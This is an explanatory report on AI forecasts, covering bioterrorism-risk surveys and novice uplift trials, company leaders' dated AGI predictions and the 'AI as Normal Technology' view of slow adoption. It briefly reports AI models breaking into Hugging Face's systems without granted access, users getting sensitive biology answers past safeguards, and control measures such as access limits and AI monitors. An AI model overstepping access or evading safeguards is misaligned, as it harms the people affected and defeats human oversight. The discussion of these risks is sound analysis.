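At 1.5% a year, this is 1 − 0.985², or about 3%. Replacing the 2 with a 10 gives the ten-year risk.

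| Assumption | One year | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 3.0% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, whereas the experts gave figures only for 2028.

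A 3% risk of an epidemic over two years leaves a 97% chance that none occurs, so even a correct warning will probably look like a false alarm. The forecast counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the additional 1.2 percentage points of risk a year amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The figure could be far higher, since some epidemics kill millions. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by one person acting alone and estimates that AI help could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for the risk model.

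The experts thought two safeguards together could remove about nine tenths of the added risk. AI companies would keep their leading models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer forbidden requests. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Homeland Security Newswire lists a November 2026 *Science* report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. The first safeguard is further from being in place, because several developers let anyone download their models, and users can quite easily remove the safeguards from these. The 0.4% forecast assumes both measures, so it doesn't describe the present situation.

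### The ability arrived years early

The median participant expected AI to match the top virology team on SecureBio's test only after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties, while o3 scored 44% on the test. AI had probably also reached another of the abilities in the survey, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

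For a forecaster who takes the condition literally, this changes the forecast a great deal. The 0.3% baseline is a weighted average of the risk with and without the ability:

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *q* is the chance that AI has the ability by early 2026, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't. Someone who thought *q* was 10% must have thought *r* was about 0.17%. Once the ability exists, the forecast rises fivefold to 1.5%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about epidemics. The equation holds for each consistent forecaster's answers but may not hold exactly for a group's medians.

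One could also reasonably conclude that 1.5% is too high. The experts probably imagined that an AI able to beat virologists on the test by 2026 would also be very useful in a laboratory. If the test was easier for AI than they expected, passing it is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed.

Later forecasts fit this second response better. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes another survey by the institute, which began after o3's result was public. Its 77 participants were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the slightly broader question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some may have been relying on safeguards, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened in 2025. But in the original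 survey, experts had given a higher risk if AI matched virologists on a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which is much closer to causing an epidemic. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that they hadn't worked out how a test score would lead to an outbreak.

### From test answers to laboratory work

Virologists need manual skill and judgement that a written test can't measure. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether AI could help people who lack both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps of making one. About half had only the internet. The others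 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Forecasters had expected AI to make a large difference. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, the median prediction was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. Experts had previously underestimated AI's test scores, but here they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The two errors suggest that test scores and laboratory success are less closely linked than the experts had assumed, and the 1.5% forecast depends on that link.

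The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added a pooled analysis, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a tenfold one very unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

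AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which casts doubt on the forecast that safeguards would reduce the risk to 0.4%. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone.

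One explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, offer another, based on the trial participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models often gave wrong advice about planning, which requires no manual skill. On one task, 56 people using AI appeared to have planned correctly, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. The reanalysis found that just 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to as much as 41%. The people who planned badly might have succeeded less often even with a good plan, since they may have been less careful in general. Still, models from 2026 no longer make these planning mistakes, so the trial's reassuring result may be out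 of date.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never much of a barrier to misuse, because the simplest routes require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since five people succeeded without AI. But more than nine in ten participants failed, even though Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Someone working in secret would have to do all of that alone.

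Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real experiments, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. A novice wouldn't know which hint to give, but a trained biologist might.

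For that reason, novices may be the wrong people to study. Anthropic found, according to the Hindustan Times, that biologists with PhDs worked much faster with its models and wrote better plans than those with only the internet, although every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each needs less help. No public trial has measured how much AI helps them in a laboratory. One of the Active Site trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. The post also warns that companies can no longer rule out danger by showing that their models do worse than experts on tests.

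### Updating a forecast that can hardly be scored

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They also estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. Forecasts that depend on what people can do in a laboratory have therefore been fairly consistent between the two panels, unlike the forecast that depended on a test score. A future survey would do better to use laboratory results as its conditions.

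The forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers look low, because much of the earlier failure came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. The forecasters may be repeating their mistake with the virology test, when they expected AI to improve slowly.

Checking the risk figures by observing whether epidemics happen is very slow. An epidemic-free 2028 would be only about 1.01 times as likely under a 0.3% forecast as under a 1.5% forecast. It would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower forecast by 10 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, but investigators would still have to establish whether people caused it and whether AI had helped.

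Without that feedback, even well-informed people give very different numbers. In the second panel's first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the 2025 study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the resulting numbers could be too high or too low.

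Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published weekly forecasts by AI models, including forecasts of biological risk. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Weekly updates could prevent a repeat of 2025, when the survey's condition came true before the institute had published the results, but the models' forecasts are just as hard to score as the survey's.

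No laboratory trial can measure how many people would want to cause an epidemic. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that the users wanted to hurt anyone, since some might have been researchers getting around restrictions on where they could use Claude.

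Active Site's next trial, which it had scheduled for late 2026, should provide better evidence about ability.

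## Dated predictions by company leaders and earlier AI pioneers

Scoring the biosecurity experts' forecasts by counting epidemics could take more than a century. Company leaders have made predictions with much shorter deadlines, several of which have passed. The boldest prediction still open dates from March 2025, when Anthropic wrote in a summary of its AI policy advice to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

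### What Anthropic predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay and repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

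AI already meets parts of the definition. One of Amodei's examples is proving unsolved theorems, which AI did in large numbers in October 2026. But Anthropic predicted AI that meets all of it.

It is hard to establish how confident Anthropic was. The summary's "We expect" implies a probability above 50%, but the formal submission, Anthropic (2025), says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which might mean 10%. The 2024 essay, which the summary cites as its source, said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. According to ThinkAIPrompt, Amodei said at Davos in January 2025, "I don't know if it'll be 2027."

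### Greenblatt's milestones

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do three things with practically no human help: AI research, the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%.

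Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards from its date for powerful AI, March 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the AI 2027 scenario had placed it in June 2025. In the scenario, powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point. Anthropic's date was only 17 months after October 2025, so he compressed the scenario's schedule to about 60% of its length.

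| Date | What the prediction implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day | About 1.6 times as fast and roughly day-long tasks in April |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks | Tasks of about half a week by November |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Far behind on tasks; speed disputed |
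| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in another language | Often possible by April |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering | No company has announced this |
| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research | Not due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not due |

The task lengths in the right-hand column are half of METR's 50% time horizons, a conversion Greenblatt suggested for estimating how AI would do on engineering tasks inside a company. Claude Mythos Preview's 17 hours in April becomes a little under nine, and the work week that METR reported in November becomes about 20 hours.

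AI kept surprisingly close to the schedule until April. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast as they would have without AI. Anthropic's best internal model matched its engineers on tasks that took them about five hours. Those engineers already knew the code, whereas Greenblatt's milestones refer to a newcomer, who might have needed a full day for the same tasks.

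After that, the schedule required AI to go from one-day tasks to two-week tasks in three months, which means doubling about every four weeks. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months.

The milestones for engineers' speed are harder to judge. Anthropic's staff said in autumn 2026 that AI made them about 12 times as productive, far above the 5 times in the September row. Greenblatt had explained in April that such answers run high because people tend to estimate how much longer their current work would take without AI, but they have shifted towards work that AI is good at. He thought people asked this question would give answers between 3 and 20 times even though the real gain was 1.6 times.

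Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's data that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by 70%. If both figures are right, Anthropic's engineers passed the September milestone even though its AI was nowhere near completing many-month tasks on its own. More likely, one of the figures is wrong, or AI is helping with research in ways other than faster engineering.

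### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main reason was that powerful AI by early 2027 would require much faster progress than existing trends. METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026. gentic.news (2026) reports that Claude Mythos had reached the 3-hour 80% horizon by late May. Greenblatt had expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row of the table, so his forecast was about eight months too slow. He had also predicted that AI companies' annualized revenue would reach $100 billion around May 2027, but by April 2026 he thought revenue from general-purpose AI might already be that high.

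His other reasons have held up better. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating ordinary professionals at something to beating all of them. He expected full automation to require a long tail of skills that most tasks of moderate length do not. He also thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering. He considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not, even if AI automated engineering by the end of 2026.

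According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt moved his forecasts earlier in February 2026, but his median was still early 2031 for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to 2020-era AI. Anthropic's date looks early even compared with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. Most of the project's methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher, a weaker system than powerful AI as Greenblatt defines it, in the second half of 2027 or later.

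### A date that keeps its distance

The dates in Amodei's statements have moved later. In March 2025 the far end of Anthropic's window was about two years away. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he called it likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That put the far end in mid-2028, still about two years away. Each statement is hedged enough to be defensible, but a reader who relied on the first would have planned for a date more than a year before mid-2028.

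Anthropic has since slowed down a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay, and that he thinks today's AI can't build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. The longest training runs take three months or more, so a model started in January would probably not be ready before April. A six-week delay could explain missing the deadline by about six weeks, but not by a year.

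### Other predictions with deadlines

The table uses quotation marks only where the wording is the speaker's own.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, early 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" (may happen) | March 2026 | Missed |
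| Amodei, 2025 | AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces most of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not met so far |
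| Mustafa Suleyman, early 2026 | AI automates white-collar work within 18 months | About mid-2027 | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | March to September 2027 | Open |

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, moved his predicted date to the end of 2026 after the first one passed. AI now outperforms nearly everyone at mathematics but still fails at ordinary office work. Because Musk never specified a test for whether his prediction had come true, his supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

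Amodei's claim about code is more precise, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Intelligibberish reports that when the six months were up, AI was helping with 70–80% of the code at Anthropic and writing over 30% of new code at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft. ThinkAIPrompt complains that Amodei then narrowed the claim to his own company. Freedom Bunker's November 2026 report gives Anthropic's figure as "more than 80%" of merged code, so it is unclear whether the company had reached 90% even then, more than a year after the deadline. Amodei was wrong about the date but right that AI would soon write most of the code at leading companies, which many people doubted in early 2025.

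Engineers also speed up less than one might expect when AI writes most of their code. Greenblatt guessed in a discussion at Redwood Research that they would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of it. If an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code and AI takes over 90% of that typing, the same work takes 73% of the time, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as fast.

Amodei's January prediction covers the rest of the engineer's job too. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* (2026) reports that he made it at Davos. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so the prediction is unlikely to come true by January.

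Amodei's September warning about a swarm taking over the internet will be hard to score at any date. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him introducing it as "my worry" and describing what AI could be capable of. If no swarm takes over the internet, he can still say that AI was capable of it but no swarm tried.

### OpenAI's research intern

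OpenAI is the only company in the table with a success. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported both of its goals when chief executive Sam Altman announced them. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, a research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

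OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. It reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices. One team had stopped holding office hours for technical problems, partly because fewer people came. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

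In the same data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction and doesn't require a success rate, so the claim is probably true. But it is little evidence of whether the 2028 goal is on schedule, because an automated researcher would need the planning and judgement that an intern can leave to other people.

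A company's goal is also easier to meet than a forecast of the same event, because the company can move staff and computers towards it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the company's two dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

### Job losses

Amodei first gave his warning about entry-level jobs in May 2025, and Longport reports that he has since repeated it. Because he gave a range of one to five years, the warning is nearly impossible to refute before 2030. The losses to expect before then depend on how fast they build up. If AI removed half of these jobs at an even pace over five years, about 16% would be gone after 19 months. If total losses instead doubled every year and reached half in May 2030, only about 5% would be gone by then, which would be hard to tell apart from the effects of an ordinary weak job market.

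In April 2026 Greenblatt didn't think AI had yet had large, widespread effects on employment. He made an exception for software, where he thought companies were hiring significantly fewer junior engineers and were more willing to lay engineers off. He guessed that much of this came from companies' uncertainty about how many programmers they would need, which gave them a reason to wait. This is one researcher's impression, and AI has improved a lot since then. If he was right, the even pace is already ruled out, but the doubling one is still possible.

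The effects may still have been small because AI made up little of the economy. Greenblatt estimated that it accounted for roughly 0.6% of American GDP. He multiplied about $100 billion of AI revenue by three to allow for its wider benefits, then assigned 65% of the result to the United States.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave an earlier deadline of 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", according to a *Fortune* headline beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). A forecast like this means something very different if it is about tasks rather than jobs. AI could become able to do most of an accountant's tasks in 2027, but firms might still keep their accountants for years to deal with clients, check the AI's work and take legal responsibility.

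In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a story set in 2028 in which office workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, companies respond by cutting more jobs, and the economy slumps. Citrini called this a scenario rather than a prediction, so a healthy economy in 2028 wouldn't prove it wrong. Readers can still ask whether each step would follow from the one before, for example whether governments would let spending fall so far without stepping in.

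### Predictions that came too early

People were confidently predicting dates for human-level AI long before today's AI companies existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many types of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals still employ them. Hinton predicted AI's progress on one task much better than its effect on the job, and Suleyman's forecast could fail in the same way.

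Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

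This is good evidence that expertise in AI didn't help people predict when human-level AI would arrive, but weaker evidence that such predictions are always too early. As long as human-level AI hasn't arrived, every prediction whose date has passed must have been too early, and nobody can yet tell which of the others will be too late. The sample also excludes sceptics, such as anyone who said in 1990 that AI would never prove an important theorem.

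Today's leaders also depart from the old pattern of predicting AGI in 20 years. Sarma and colleagues note that some of them expect it within one to four years. Such a short forecast is much riskier for the speaker, who will still be in the job when the date arrives.

### What leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders see unreleased models, which were the most valuable part of METR's evidence at Anthropic. But these models are usually only months ahead of public ones, so seeing them helps a chief executive predict the next several months much more than the year after. Leaders with similar access also disagree. Zero Shot Press reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pushed back on the panel where Amodei spoke of 6 to 12 months. It gives Hassabis's estimate as a 50% chance of transformative AGI by 2030.

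Leaders also profit when people believe their forecasts. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei called for a slowdown in September while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that Musk, who supported the call, runs a company that had raised $20 billion. Early dates make a company look valuable, and frightening forecasts can justify rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes Amodei's proposals on the second ground, according to Freedom Bunker. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

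Self-interest doesn't explain everything Amodei has done. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whatever their motives, company leaders have recently made more accurate forecasts than most people. When Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events in October 2026, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little progress.

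Their dates are therefore worth taking seriously as early estimates, especially for abilities that their own companies are building. Their predictions about employment deserve less trust, because employment depends on what millions of other firms do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An easier improvement would be for Anthropic to publish the intermediate predictions that Greenblatt had to invent for it.

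## The opposing forecast that AI will spread like earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because most firms will change slowly. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which were hugely important but took effect slowly and were shaped by people's choices. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that this growth leads quickly to mass unemployment or loss of control.

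### Four stages with their own speed limits

They split technological change into stages and ask what slows each one. The AI examples in this table come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Alternating and direct current | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | Electric motors for factories | AI code editors | Making a product reliable enough to trust |
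| Early adoption | Owners replace steam engines | Individuals build simple apps | Learning new habits |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign whole factories | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws |

Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was because a steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one giant shaft, and an owner who merely replaced the steam engine gained little. The large gains came from giving each workstation its own motor and rearranging the building around the work, which took years of trial and error in every industry.

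Product development is also slower when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through similar trial and error, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let early versions drive freely on public roads. Hospitals have reason for caution too. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

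Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a saving of about 25% in the hours when people used it:

productivity gain ≈ share of hours with AI × saving in those hours

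If AI became twice as helpful but people used it no more often, the gain would still be at most 1.75%. Without that improvement, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to produce a 10% gain.

This calculation treats AI as a tool that helps a person through an hour of work. When agents work alone, their output no longer depends on how many hours people spend using them. OpenAI's research staff, for example, already use about three workdays of agent effort for each day of their own. The 2024 formula could therefore badly underestimate the effect of agents, at least where people don't have to check everything the agents do.

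### What they predict and what would change their minds

People from the AI 2027 project have asked Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

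They expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences, and they expect no sudden shock to the economy if a company announces AGI. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think much of what happens in politics is unpredictable and teams of good forecasters with simple tools are already close to the limit. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

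Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that human ability depends mostly on tools, training and data, and that AI will improve those too. Forecasting tournaments can test their prediction, though they admit it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration, which could matter if the result is close.

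They don't think a breakthrough in AI's abilities would count against their view, just as they didn't count the disappointing reception of GPT-5 in its favour. But they admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

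Their forecast is therefore conditional too. Their view has also shifted somewhat. The 2025 guide described AI researchers as "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, while the keynote urged people to take it seriously, though Narayanan added that he wasn't losing much sleep over it. A reader who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 could accept nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about earlier technologies and still doubt that they will apply in 2028.

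### Control through limits on power

The case against an AI takeover depends on a distinction between capability, the ability to solve a given task, and power, the ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence generally assume that very capable AI will somehow gain power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this will work reliably and would rather limit the AI's power.

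They use Amodei's definition of powerful AI as an example. It includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if somebody gives it the necessary access. A company could have a model capable of all three without giving it that access.

Engineers already have many ways to control an AI system. They can give it only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and have a simpler, more reliable AI monitor it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Kapoor and Narayanan think businesses will have strong incentives to use such controls, because an AI that acts without oversight can do expensive damage.

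This usefully corrects arguments that treat intelligence as enough to gain control. A badly motivated AI with no access to anything important can do little harm. However, access controls are software, and AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had given them access to. Better isolation might have stopped them, which would support the pair's approach. But the incident makes it harder to accept their 2025 claim that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

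Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For such cases they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society, and they say governments have been reluctant to invest in it. An AI acting against its own developers wouldn't need to wait for adoption either. Rebutting a takeover forecast therefore requires the argument about control, even if the argument about the economy is entirely right.

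The journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay and agrees with its account of jobs, but considers AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that someone can consistently hold both views, because their arguments on the two subjects hardly overlap.

### Jobs, output and revenue

The American economy looked ordinary in spring 2026, with average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's evidence. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Thompson quotes, said AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. In November, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI in a way so normal it was boring.

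All this fits the forecast, but it is weak evidence against a takeoff in 2027, because the AI 2027 scenario also had a fairly ordinary economy until late 2026. In an essay at Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that predictions of explosive and of more gradual change don't differ much until AI becomes extremely capable. He added "much" after Lifland objected that some useful evidence should appear earlier.

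GDP may also be a poor measure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says computers and the iPhone produced no visible jump in GDP because their effects were spread over many years, and he expects the same of AI.

Use of particular products can change faster than the electricity comparison suggests. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as evidence of slow adoption. Use of reasoning rose sharply, however, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users had previously had to select a reasoning model from a menu, an obstacle OpenAI could remove in one update. But doctors' habits changed slowly. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

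Revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that AI companies' sales had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that this outweighed anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. Newman replied that combined annualized sales of about $60 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic were extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for AI as capable as its test scores implied. Both points are fair, because customers can buy a lot of AI while using only part of what it can do.

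The next two years should be more informative. If the industry's annual revenue started at $100 billion in 2026 and grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2028, or 1% of world output. At the eightfold annual rate of early 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion, more than 5%. The slower growth would be compatible with decades of gradual change, but the faster growth would be very hard to explain that way, even allowing for AI companies selling to one another.

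### Mathematics and software

In a January 2026 essay, Narayanan distinguished between closed domains, which have complete rules, and open ones such as law. AI can play millions of games of chess and learn immediately which moves won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on each. Mathematical proof is much closer to chess, because a computer can check every step. The wave of mathematical problems solved in October 2026 therefore fits the distinction.

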